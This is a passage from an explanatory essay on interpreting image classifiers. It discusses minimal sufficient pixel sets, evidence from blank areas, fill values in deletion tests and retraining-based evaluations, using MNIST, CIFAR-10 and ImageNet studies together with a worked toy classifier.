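Many of the convolutional network's subsets make sense. Parallel slanted lines are part of how people write a 4, and Carter and colleagues point out that the pattern never occurs in other digits. A person who sees only those lines might hesitate, but people can answer "I don't know", while the network has to divide its confidence among ten digits. Someone who knew that the fragment came from one of ten centred digits might well choose 4 too. The network needs unusually few pixels to reach a confidence of 0.7, though even that is hard to judge without asking people to name the same fragments.

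The fully connected network's scattered pixels are better candidates for a cue that people ignore, but most of them lie on the digit, where people also look. Nothing in the MNIST results resembles the toy classifier's speck.

The 2019 paper does compare a network with people, but on the beer reviews. Annotators had marked the sentences that described each beer's aroma. When Carter and colleagues gave the network only those sentences, its prediction often fell well short of its prediction for the whole review, so what people found relevant was often not enough for the network. They also tested the method on DNA, using proteins whose binding sequences biologists already knew. Across 422 datasets, the sufficient subsets matched the known sequences better than other methods' selections did. The search can evidently recover a meaningful pattern when the network has learned one, so a subset that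 looks meaningless deserves some attention.

### Photographs with 95 per cent of the pixels missing

The search found much stranger subsets in photographs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran it on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes. They call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

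For three convolutional networks tested on CIFAR-10 (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16), an average of 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the pixels, or about 22 to 26 out of 1,024, was enough for 99 per cent confidence. To a person, these subsets look like scattered coloured dots. Overconfidence explains only part of why so few pixels were enough. When the two ResNets' confidence was rescaled to match how often they were right, the averages rose only to 2.9 and 3.5 per cent.

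Carter and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of pixels in each image that survived the search longest. They tested the original networks on these images and also trained new networks on them. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks got right.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| full | selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
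| full | random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The original networks did about as well on the selected pixels as on whole photographs, and were slightly more confident. With random pixels they did no better than guessing. The search tries about half a million deletions per image and keeps those that best preserve the network's own answer, which makes this difference less surprising. The result shows that such subsets exist in almost every photograph, but not whether the network used those pixels when it saw the full image.

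Four people labelled 100 of the photographs with only 5, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels left. The networks had labelled all 100 correctly with at least 99 per cent confidence.

| Pixels kept | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| 100% (earlier estimate) | about 94% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did a little better because colour is a clue, with blue dots making an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely. Only four people took part, and they saw the sparsest images first and had no practice examples. But the gap between their 19 per cent and the networks' near-perfect score is far too large for these details to explain.

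However, other networks also do poorly on these subsets. Carter and colleagues gave the subsets selected by ResNet18 to a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start. It got 25.8 per cent right, while ResNet20 got 29.2 per cent and VGG16 got 27.5. These scores are much closer to the people's than to the 94.8 per cent scored by the network used in the search, though the comparison with people is rough because they saw subsets from earlier versions of the networks. So the human test doesn't show that networks in general use a cue that people overlook. Most of the gap probably arises because the search fits each subset to one particular network.

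### Plates, bamboo and the edges of the frame

Carter and colleagues tested Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet and found that an average of 9.1 per cent of the image was enough for 90 per cent confidence. Many of the kept pixels lay outside the object. For "pizza" they were on the rim of the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" and "street sign" they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the kept pixels were concentrated along the borders, and Carter and colleagues infer from this that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

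The bamboo result is plausible, since pandas and bamboo often appear together in photographs. The border result is more doubtful. The full search would need about four billion runs for one ImageNet photograph, so the researchers used a faster version that ranks the remaining pixels by gradient and deletes 100 at a time. On CIFAR-10, this version produced subsets concentrated near the edges, a different pattern from that of the full search.

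The full search also favoured the edge of the image. With ResNet20, the kept pixels piled up along the bottom. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from the way the search handled ties, so they broke ties at random, and the pixels moved towards the middle. Ties are presumably common because the confidence is so close to 1 that many deletions don't change it measurably. They reply that the classifier's output confirmed every subset as sufficient, whichever search found it. This shows that the border pixels are enough, but it doesn't show that the network relied on them, because a different search may find equally good subsets in the middle of the same photograph.

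### Are the dots real patterns in the data?

Carter and colleagues regard the new networks in the CIFAR-10 table as their main evidence that the dots are more than a quirk of one network. These networks had never seen a full photograph, but they learned from the selected pixels and classified up to 95 per cent of new images correctly. They conclude that the dots are valid statistical patterns in the dataset, so a high test score can't be used to tell whether a network relies on them. In *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, MIT EECS's account of the study for general readers, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem".

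Another explanation for the high scores is that the search keeps the pixels that support the first network's label, so the choice of pixels can reveal that label apart from anything the pixels themselves show. If so, a new network of any design should do about as well as the network that selected the pixels. The supplementary results largely fit this. ResNet20 scores 92.5 per cent on full photographs, but 94.9 per cent when trained and tested on the pixels that ResNet18 selected, which is close to ResNet18's own 95.2 per cent. ResNet18 drops to 92.5 per cent on the pixels that ResNet20 selected. It is hard to see how ResNet20 could improve by more than two points with 95 per cent of every photograph removed, unless the selection of pixels revealed ResNet18's answers.

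The new networks also do badly on full photographs. The two ResNets get about 21 per cent right and VGG16 about 42. Carter and colleagues reasonably say that a full photograph is very unlike anything these networks saw in training, but then we can learn little from the experiment about what networks learn from ordinary photographs. One way to measure the leak would be to paint every kept pixel white and train on the positions alone.

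Random selection can't leak the label, yet the pixels it keeps hold a surprising amount of information. Networks trained on a random 5 per cent of the pixels classify about half of CIFAR-10 correctly. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reaches 64.5 per cent accuracy after training on a random tenth of the pixels, compared with 71.4 per cent for a selected tenth and 77.2 per cent for the standard network on full images. When the right label only has to be among the network's top five, random pixels do slightly better than selected ones, at 85.4 against 83.7 per cent. Photographs are very redundant, but a random tenth of an ImageNet photograph is also nearly 9,000 points spread over the whole scene. These may preserve the object's rough outline and colours, which are cues that people use too.

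Carter and colleagues also looked for remedies. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient subsets larger and raised accuracy, as one would expect if each network responds to different pixels and the average depends on all of them. Deleting a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing also enlarged the subsets. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on ordinary test images and raised it by 6 points on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

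### Newer networks

The networks in the 2020 study were mostly older convolutional designs, plus one example from a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet networks, some with about a billion weights. They looked for small sets of pixels that preserve the label, however low the confidence.

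| Network family | Average share of the image that was enough |
|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA | 5–7% |
| ViT | 10–16% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% |
| Inception | 23–25% |

Classifiers still need only a few pixels, and the newest families need the fewest. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. Another possibility is that these networks handle damaged images better. EVA and ConvNext-V2 were first trained to predict the contents of masked regions, so a mostly blank photograph is closer to their training data than to Inception's.

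The sets from different designs overlapped little. On a scale from 0 for no shared pixels to 1 for identical sets, pairs of the best networks from the five families scored between 0.14 and 0.30. But the sets look less strange than the dots of 2020. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the sets found by their search tool almost always lay on or overlapped the object. Still, a network's set sometimes lacks what a person would look for. The best networks all mistook a grey fox for a hyena, and none of their sets included the black-striped tail by which people recognise the fox.

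The size of a sufficient set of pixels is not yet a dependable warning of error, because two studies found opposite patterns. In the earlier study, on CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images had slightly larger sets, by about 2.6 per cent of the image. The studies used different datasets and also defined "enough" differently, since one required a fixed confidence and the other required only the label.

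The search method affects how meaningful the sets of pixels look. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) gradually adjust a mask until the visible part of a photograph preserves the network's output. They replace the rest with blurred and distorted versions of the same photograph, and the result must hold under small rotations, shifts and changes of colour. Isolated dots that work only in one exact arrangement should fail this test, and the masks are compact and mostly follow the object. When the researchers kept the top tenth of the pixels and filled the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, two vision transformers still gave the target label average probabilities of 74 and 76 per cent.

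Trędowicz and colleagues also checked whether networks disagree because of chance in the search. Repeated searches on one network gave masks for the label that shared about 60 per cent of their combined area, compared with about 13 per cent for masks from a transformer and a convolutional network. Different parts of an object therefore seem to be sufficient for different networks, although people may recognise the object from either part. The smallest sets can still be hard to interpret, as *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes that searches of trained networks often return subsets that don't match human intuition.

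Researchers can also build the restriction into the classifier. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a classifier together with a second network that masks part of each image with noise before classification. On ImageNet, the classifier got 68.0 per cent right from masked images, against 70.2 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. The classifier receives only the visible pixels, so nobody has to guess whether they were enough. However, the masking network receives the whole photograph, so the shape of its mask could carry information about the label, as the choice of dots could on CIFAR-10. Formby and colleagues also warn that the masks do not fully explain how the network classifies images.

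Context can be enough even for models that answer questions about pictures in words. *Seeing without Looking*, a 2026 study of such models, removed the object that a question was about and found that the models often still confidently said it was there, apparently because the rest of the scene made it likely. People also use context and would expect a kettle in a kitchen, but unlike these models, they would normally notice that it was missing.

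## Empty areas as evidence

The toy classifier's formula, z = −2 + 3a + 3s + b − 6k, gives the largest weight to k, the ink in the area that is empty in a 7. Ink there counts against "7" twice as much as the bar counts for it. Filling the area with black can't show this because it leaves the image unchanged and the confidence at 0.993.

Other fill values do change the image.

| Value written into the empty area | Log-odds z | Confidence in "7" | Label |
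|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 5 | 0.993 | 7 |
| 0.5 (average) | 2 | 0.881 | 7 |
| 1 (full ink) | −1 | 0.269 | 1 |

The middle row shows the effect of filling the empty area with the dataset average, if half of the training images have ink there. This lowers the score for "7" as much as blacking out the bar does. Filling the area with full ink changes the label, even though the bar, speck and stem are all still there. The toy classifier therefore uses *evidence from absence*, meaning support for a label that comes from an area being empty.

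Attribution methods that compare an image with a blank one, such as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, also give no importance to pixels that are blank in both. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the analogy of a patient whose blood sugar level is zero. If the reference level is also zero, the method gives blood sugar no importance, although such a level would be fatal. Any single reference colour has this effect on pixels of that colour, which is part of the wider problem of choosing a fill value.

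### How much a blank pixel can count for

The scale that Bach and colleagues used, from −1 for blank paper to 1 for ink, lets blank areas contribute to the scores as well. The toy classifier shows what this does to an attribution. On the new scale, the same log-odds are

z = −1.5 + 1.5a + 1.5s + 0.5b − 3k

and the test image still gets z = 5. But multiplying each weight by its pixel value now gives 3 for the empty area and 1.5 for the bar, whereas on the old scale it gave 0 and 3. The classifier is the same and only the neutral point has moved, from blank paper to halfway between paper and ink. An attribution map that ranks a blank area above a stroke, or the reverse, may only reflect this choice.

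Another neutral point, suggested by the training images, is not knowing what the pixel contains. Suppose that 2 per cent of 7s and 40 per cent of 1s have ink at a certain pixel. Finding ink there changes the log-odds of "7" against "1" by log(0.02/0.40) = −3.0. Finding it blank changes them by log(0.98/0.60) = +0.49. The blank pixel is much weaker evidence than the inked one, but most of an MNIST image is blank, so the evidence from blank pixels can add up to a large amount. The total isn't simply the sum of the individual changes, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. If no digit ever has ink at a pixel, as at the outer edge of the frame, finding it blank provides no evidence.

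### Ink that would change the label

To test whether a classifier relies on an empty area, we have to add ink there. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents an explanation method built on this idea, using two terms from medicine. A *pertinent positive* is something whose presence is enough for the classification, and a *pertinent negative* is something that must be absent for the classification to hold. In the paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

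For a digit, the pertinent positive is a small part of the existing ink that gets the same label by itself on a black background, so it is a kind of sufficient set. The pertinent negative is a small amount of ink, added to blank pixels only, that changes the label. To find it, the method looks for the addition δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

c · max(s_old − s_new, −κ) + β · Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ · (rebuilding error)

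Here s_old is the score for the original label and s_new is the highest score for any other label, both measured after the addition. The first term rewards a change of label, up to a margin κ. The next two keep the added ink sparse and faint. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress digits and rebuild them. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so this term penalises additions that make the image unlike a digit. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. The search for a pertinent positive is similar, except that it keeps parts of the existing ink and rewards the original label.

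In the toy classifier's 7, the only blank group is k. Adding ink there gives z = 5 − 6k, which falls below zero once the ink passes five-sixths of full strength. The absence of ink in k is therefore the pertinent negative. Since the speck alone is enough for "7", an explanation could name the speck and the empty area and leave out the bar.

Dhurandhar and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network with 99.4 per cent accuracy on MNIST. The method added a short horizontal line at the top of a 3, which changed the network's label to 5. A horizontal line also changed the label of a 4 to 9, and another addition changed the label of a 7 to 9. These results don't look strange, since a person would also read a 4 with a closed top as a 9.

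The autoencoder may account for some of this resemblance. Dhurandhar and colleagues included it to make the results more realistic and closer to human intuition. Without it, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to label a 2. With it, the method kept a much thicker tail and more of the curve, but the network's confidence was the same, so the extra pixels weren't necessary for the label. However, Dhurandhar and colleagues also found the results without the autoencoder quite convincing, and the added strokes followed the same pattern, though they were fainter.

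They report that every pertinent positive kept its label and every pertinent negative changed it. The search only accepts candidates that do this, so the perfect score shows that the search always succeeded, not that the explanations are right. They did not test the digit explanations on people, but they did ask experts about 45 invoices that another network had rated for fraud risk. The experts accepted 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives.

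Adding ink has a clear meaning only when blank areas have one fixed value. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, point out that raising pixel values towards a bright background in a colour photograph can make the object vanish, even though the method would count this as an addition. They warn that even in grey images, the added part may make no sense to a person when the whole image looks realistic. Their version adds recognisable features, such as a moustache on a face, instead of raising pixel brightness.

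### Does the blank support one label, or does the ink support another?

Bach and colleagues' attribution maps marked the open top of a 4 as strong evidence for "4", and the open left side of a 3 as evidence for "3". To test this, they flipped blank pixels to ink in the 1,011 test images of a 3 and the 983 of a 4, starting with the pixels the maps scored highest. The classifier's output for the true digit fell fast, and the 3s turned into 8s. They conclude that researchers shouldn't grade an attribution map by how well it stays on the strokes, since this would penalise a map for correctly marking a gap.

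But adding ink can change the label for two reasons. In the toy classifier, ink in the empty area lowers the log-odds by 6, which could come from a lower score for "7" or a higher score for "1". With only two labels, the output is the same either way. With ten labels, lowering the score for "7" makes all nine other labels more likely, while raising the score for "1" makes only "1" more likely. In the second case, it would be more natural to call the ink evidence for "1" than to call the blank area evidence for "7".

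Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study the first case inside networks. They define a unit as encoding the absence of a pattern if adding the pattern to the image lowers the unit's output. Such a unit needs only a negative weight on whatever detects the pattern and a positive contribution from elsewhere, such as another pattern or a constant.

In one experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones. Its output for "no green pixel" was positive without the green pixel and negative with it. An ordinary attribution map for that label can't show the green pixel's effect, because researchers make such maps on images that have the label, and these contain no green pixel to mark. They instead made the map on images with a green pixel, and the pixel received a negative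 score. They also search for the image patches that lower a unit's output the most, whereas researchers usually look for those that raise it.

They applied the second method to photographs. For each unit in the final layer of an ImageNet network, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 for the unedited photographs, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with one of the patches that lowered the unit's output most. The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer. These counts are less striking than they look because the activation in the two convolutional networks is an average over the whole image, so pasting in a patch chosen for its very low response will lower it almost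 automatically.

Hesse and colleagues pasted eight such patches along the borders of photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The label changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But the patches can also show something that supports another label, such as part of a different dog. When Hesse and colleagues ruled this out by preventing any unit's activation from rising above its original level, the rates fell to 8.2 per cent for the chosen patches and 3.5 per cent for random ones. So losing evidence from absence is enough to change some labels, but most of the 84 per cent probably depended on support for other labels. They consider the 8.2 per cent conservative because they chose the patches to suppress only one unit.

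A network can also learn from an absence that no expert would use. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign image in a training set of skin lesion photographs, and to none of the malignant ones. They trained networks with and without a penalty on the patch's attribution score. The table gives the percentage of new images that the networks classified correctly, averaged over the two labels.

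| Penalty during training | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 51 | 2 |
| on the patch's score for "benign" | 92 | 77 | 41 |
| on its scores for both labels | 89 | 81 | 59 |

Without a penalty, the network labelled nearly everything without a patch as malignant. The usual penalty discouraged it from using the patch as evidence for "benign", but the missing patch could still support "malignant". Penalising both kinds of evidence gave 81 per cent on images without patches, matching a network trained without the added patches. Some of the bias seems to remain, though Hesse and colleagues conclude that this method removes it. The network got 88 per cent of malignant images right without patches but only 43 per cent with them.

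### Gaps in a shape and blank space around it

People also rely on many of the blank areas in digits, so a network that uses the background is not necessarily using something people ignore. A reader has to notice the open left side of a 3 to tell it from an 8. Pursuit's *What makes us mistake 1 number 4 another?* reports that Australians and Taiwanese confused digits with similar curves, such as 8, 3 and 9, or similar openness, such as 2 and 7. For printed letters, *Features for Identification of Uppercase and Lowercase Letters* found that the most important features for human readers are the places where lines end, which are always next to blank paper.

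Attribution maps of digit networks often mark the same gaps. In a map from the documentation for SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, the blank middle matters for a 0, and the missing connection at the top distinguishes a 4 from a 9. cgarbin, in *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, calls this an essential part of the explanation. SHAP can give blank pixels a score because it compares the image with other images in which some of those pixels contain ink.

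Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, interprets a similar map less favourably. A fully connected network with only 24 hidden units misclassified a 4 as a 9. The map showed little importance for the cross-bar and more for the upper stem and the empty space next to it. Kumar regards the cross-bar as the most important difference between the two digits and attributes the error to the network ignoring it. But a 9 also has a stroke at about that height, at the bottom of its loop, while a 4 usually lacks the stroke that closes the top. The network may have used the right area but weighted it badly. One map of one image can't show which explanation is correct, and Kumar didn't test the network by adding ink to the empty space.

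Blank pixels far from any stroke are better candidates for a cue that people ignore. A pixel well to the left of an upright 1 is blank, while many 0s have ink there, so the blank pixel is evidence against "0". This is true only because MNIST digits share a size and position. If the 1 moves a few pixels to the left, a person reads it just as easily, but the evidence at that pixel may disappear. An empty pixel in a necessary set, or in a set proved sufficient, could be of either kind.

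Adding ink at one place doesn't show whether the network uses a gap as part of the digit's shape or uses a fixed position in the frame. In the toy classifier, k could be a gap between strokes or a distant corner, and z would be −1 in both cases. A better test is to move the digit and add the ink again, once at the same place in the frame and once at the same place relative to the strokes. The ink should have its effect in the gap if the network uses the gap as part of the shape, and at the original place in the frame if it uses a fixed position. The move has to be small, since the training set may not include off-centre digits.

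Bach and colleagues shifted the digits by up to four pixels in each direction during training to force the network to use shape instead of absolute position. Its maps still marked the open top of the 4 and the open side of the 3, which suggests that it had learned the gaps as parts of the digits. Position is still useful after these shifts, though, because a pixel ten columns to the left of a centred, upright 1 stays blank after all of them.

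## What replaces a deleted pixel, and the shape of the hole

A deletion test compares the network's output on an original image with its output on an edited copy, where new pixel values replace the deleted ones. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the original pixels or the presence of the new ones. This is the main objection to step 2 of the argument, which concludes from a changed output that the network relied on the deleted cue.

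In a linear classifier, the old and new values matter equally. If the experimenter overwrites pixel values xᵢ, which have weights wᵢ, with fill values vᵢ, the log-odds fall by

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − vᵢ)

added up over the deleted pixels. The toy classifier's speck has full ink and a weight of 3, so deleting it lowers the log-odds by 3(1 − v). Suppose that the training set has as many 7s as 1s, and that 80 per cent of the 7s and none of the 1s have the speck. The dataset average at that place is then 0.4, and the common fills give these results:

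| What replaces the speck | Log-odds z | Confidence in "7" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (intact image) | 5 | 0.993 |
| black (0) | 2 | 0.881 |
| dataset average (0.4) | 3.2 | 0.961 |
| noise (ink or blank, equally likely) | 5 or 2, average 3.5 | average 0.937 |
| plausible content for a 7 (ink in 80% of cases) | 5 or 2, average 4.4 | average 0.971 |

The rows differ because each compares the original with a different alternative. Black fill shows what the classifier would output if that part of the paper were blank. The average shows how much the speck adds beyond the usual contents of its place. In a linear classifier, using the average gives the same log-odds as trying the contents of every training image there and averaging the results, but in a neural network it may not. Noise shows whether the output stays the same despite interference, and plausible content shows how much the speck adds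 to what the rest of the image already implies. Blurring turns a stroke into a grey smear in the same place, so it tests the network's reliance on exact edges more than its reliance on the stroke. The toy classifier has too few pixels to illustrate this.

Noise can do far more damage than the table suggests, because it adds marks as well as removing them. Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, trained a convolutional network on 750 clean MNIST images per digit, converted to pure black and white. It classified more than 96 per cent of clean test images correctly, but fell to chance level when they added random black and white specks at a noise level of 0.15. Replacing a random 30 per cent of the pixels with the dataset average did far less harm to the network that Subramanian and colleagues tested. The two networks were trained differently, so the results aren't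 directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the specks of ink added to the blank background.

### Black fill on handwritten digits

Black fill erases ink from an MNIST digit without leaving a visible hole, because the background is also black. In a photograph, a black square would look like an object. Black is therefore the least conspicuous fill for digits, but the edited image can look like a different digit. A 7 without its bar looks like a 1, and an 8 without its left arcs looks like a 3. A network that changes its label in these cases has not made a mistake, since a person would change the label too.

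Deleting the top bar of a 7 this way shows which strokes separate it from a 1. It doesn't show how the network copes with missing information, because no information is missing from the edited image. The blank paper where the bar used to be is evidence for a 1. Someone who knew that a card was covering the top of the digit would say it could be a 7 or a 1, but the classifier can't tell that the top is covered, because the deleted pixels have the same values as blank paper.

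Replacing deleted pixels with flat grey keeps the hole from looking like ink or paper, but the image then no longer resembles the training images.

### When the network reacts to the hole

An *off-distribution image* is unlike any that the classifier was trained on. Training constrains the classifier's output on images like the training ones but leaves it largely unconstrained on others. For example, suppose we add the term −8s(1 − s) to the toy classifier's log-odds. The term is zero when the speck has full ink (s = 1) or none (s = 0). If every training image is one or the other, the term never affects the output during training, so removing it would not reduce the training loss.

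Black fill still gives z = 2. But with the average fill of 0.4, the new term subtracts 1.92, which lowers z to 1.28 and the confidence from 0.961 to 0.782. The speck now looks more important with the average fill than with black. If the term is +8s(1 − s) instead, z is 5.12, slightly above its value for the intact image, and the speck appears not to matter. All three classifiers give identical answers on every training image.

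In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large such reactions can be. Their ResNet-50 networks classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Evidently, the damaged photographs still contained most of what the original networks needed, and those networks failed mainly because the photographs were unfamiliar.

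In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's answers drifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network labelled one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed. Its labels changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels were unrelated to the original.

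They call this *missingness bias*, and tested its effect on LIME, a widely used method that scores regions of an image by switching them on and off, by running it on the ResNet with eight fill colours. LIME's top-ranked regions agreed across colours little more than random choices would. Blacking out those regions also changed the network's label no faster than blacking out random ones.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to digits. Unlike MNIST, ImageNet has labels for things that look like a grid of black squares. But a digit network has no "none of these" output, so any response to a grey square will appear as support for some digit.

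### Retraining on the deleted images

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to make the edited images familiar. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows.

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 10 or 50 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the edited training images and measure their accuracy on the edited test images.

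If accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method were no better than picking pixels at random. Yet on MNIST, without retraining, Subramanian and colleagues did far more damage by deleting the pixels with the largest gradients than by deleting random ones. The datasets differ, but the results are compatible because a ranking can be good at finding pixels a trained network is sensitive to and still be poor at finding those that carry irreplaceable information.

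Only the first kind of pixel is relevant to step 2. Suppose an experimenter deletes the speck from every image and retrains the toy classifier. The new classifier can use the bar, so its accuracy may hardly change. The speck will then look unimportant, even though the original classifier gave it as much weight as the bar. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being examined, and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant cues have been deleted.

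Hooker and colleagues checked their method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which held information about the label. They deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important and removed those first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until only the four were left. They count this as a success for retraining, since it exposed a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a model fitted to such data will normally give the 12 some weight to cancel that noise in the other four. If so, the test without retraining correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12.

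Another weakness of retraining is that the shape of the holes can reveal the label, as may have happened on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on that dataset, and for three of the attribution methods accuracy held steady until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Either these methods had missed the pixels that mattered, or the holes traced the object closely enough for the retrained networks to recognise it. The score also depends on how smooth the attribution map is. Smoothing one method's maps raised its score to the level of two smoother methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that fills holes with estimates based on the surrounding pixels.

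### Training with holes from the start

Researchers can also train a single network on images with random deletions and then use it for every test. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet this way, removing half of the patches at random, and its predicted labels became much more stable under deletion.

For MNIST, this line of work goes back to 2006, when Globerson and Roweis introduced the "nightmare at test time", a scenario in which some of the inputs available during training disappear when the classifier is in use. Their classifier, FDROP, is trained for the most damaging deletions possible. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) instead trained linear classifiers for random deletions, by minimising the average error over all the ways pixels might go missing. They tested these classifiers by setting a random share of the test pixels to zero.

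With half of the pixels deleted, this training improved performance by 40, 47 or 60 per cent, depending on which error measure it minimised (quadratic, exponential or logistic). Each figure compares the classifier with one trained on the same error measure without deletions, not with FDROP. The figures are presumably relative reductions in the error rate, in which case a 60 per cent improvement would reduce an error rate of 30 per cent to 12. The logistic version also beat FDROP at every level of deletion. Van der Maaten and colleagues tuned each classifier on images with the same share of pixels missing as in the test, which gave it an advantage it would not have if that share were unknown in advance.

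*Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Training with deletions helped the linear version when over 10 per cent of the pixels were missing, and a version with one layer of learned features when over 20 per cent were missing. Ordinary training seems to be enough for smaller random losses, as it was for Subramanian and colleagues' network.

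However, training with deletions changes which cues a classifier uses. Chen and colleagues set each pixel to zero with probability q and otherwise multiply it by 1/(1 − q), which keeps its average value the same. In a linear classifier, these random changes give the score a variance of

q/(1 − q) × Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

and a high variance makes errors more likely, so training pushes it down. Take q = 0.5, a speck made of one pixel with a weight of 3, and a bar made of ten pixels with a weight of 0.3 each. With full ink, both add 3 to the score. But the speck contributes 9 to the variance and the bar only 0.9, so training will tend to shift weight from the speck to the bar.

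A network trained this way gives more trustworthy answers on images with holes. It is also less likely to depend on the small cues the tests are meant to find, so if the tests find none, an ordinary network may still use them.

### Plausible contents

Another approach keeps the original network and fills the hole with something that could really have been there. Ideally, the experimenter would try many such fillings and average the outputs:

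average of f(x_S, X), with X drawn from the contents that occur together with x_S

where x_S are the visible pixels and X is the filling. Every image in this average is realistic, so the off-distribution objection no longer applies, provided that the program that generates the fillings is accurate.

A good fill may put back the cue that the test is meant to remove. In the table at the start of this section, the plausible fill restores the speck in 80 per cent of cases, and the log-odds fall by only 0.6 on average. If every 7 had the speck, the fill would restore it every time and the log-odds would stay at 5. The test would then show no effect, although the classifier gives the speck a weight of 3. This matters because a network is likely to learn a cue that always accompanies a digit.

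*Back to the Baseline* describes the choice of fill as a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image realistic. It measures information removal by how far the network's scores fall, and realism by how close the network's internal activity on the edited image stays to its activity on ordinary images. None of the fills it tested did well on both measures, and filling holes with a generated reconstruction did not solve the problem.

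The study proposes a different fill for each network, an image that brings the activity in the layer before the output to zero. This improved the trade-off, but two networks tested this way receive different edited images, which makes it harder to compare them with each other or with people.

### Leaving the hole out

With a vision transformer, an experimenter can delete part of an image without filling the hole. The transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and the experimenter can leave some tokens out. When Jain and colleagues did this, a transformer usually kept its original label after losing large parts of a photograph, and when the label did change, it changed to something related. LIME's top regions now mattered more than random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025)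 gives examples of the same contrast, in which transformers still classified images correctly without the discarded tokens, while ResNet-50 mislabeled masked versions of the same images.

Removing tokens seems to disturb a transformer much less than black squares disturb a ResNet, even though the transformer normally receives a full set of tokens during training. But this method is of limited use for digits. A 16×16-pixel patch would cover a third of an MNIST image, so the transformer would need much smaller patches. The fully connected and convolutional networks used in most digit experiments can't leave out part of their input.

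### How much the fill changes the scores

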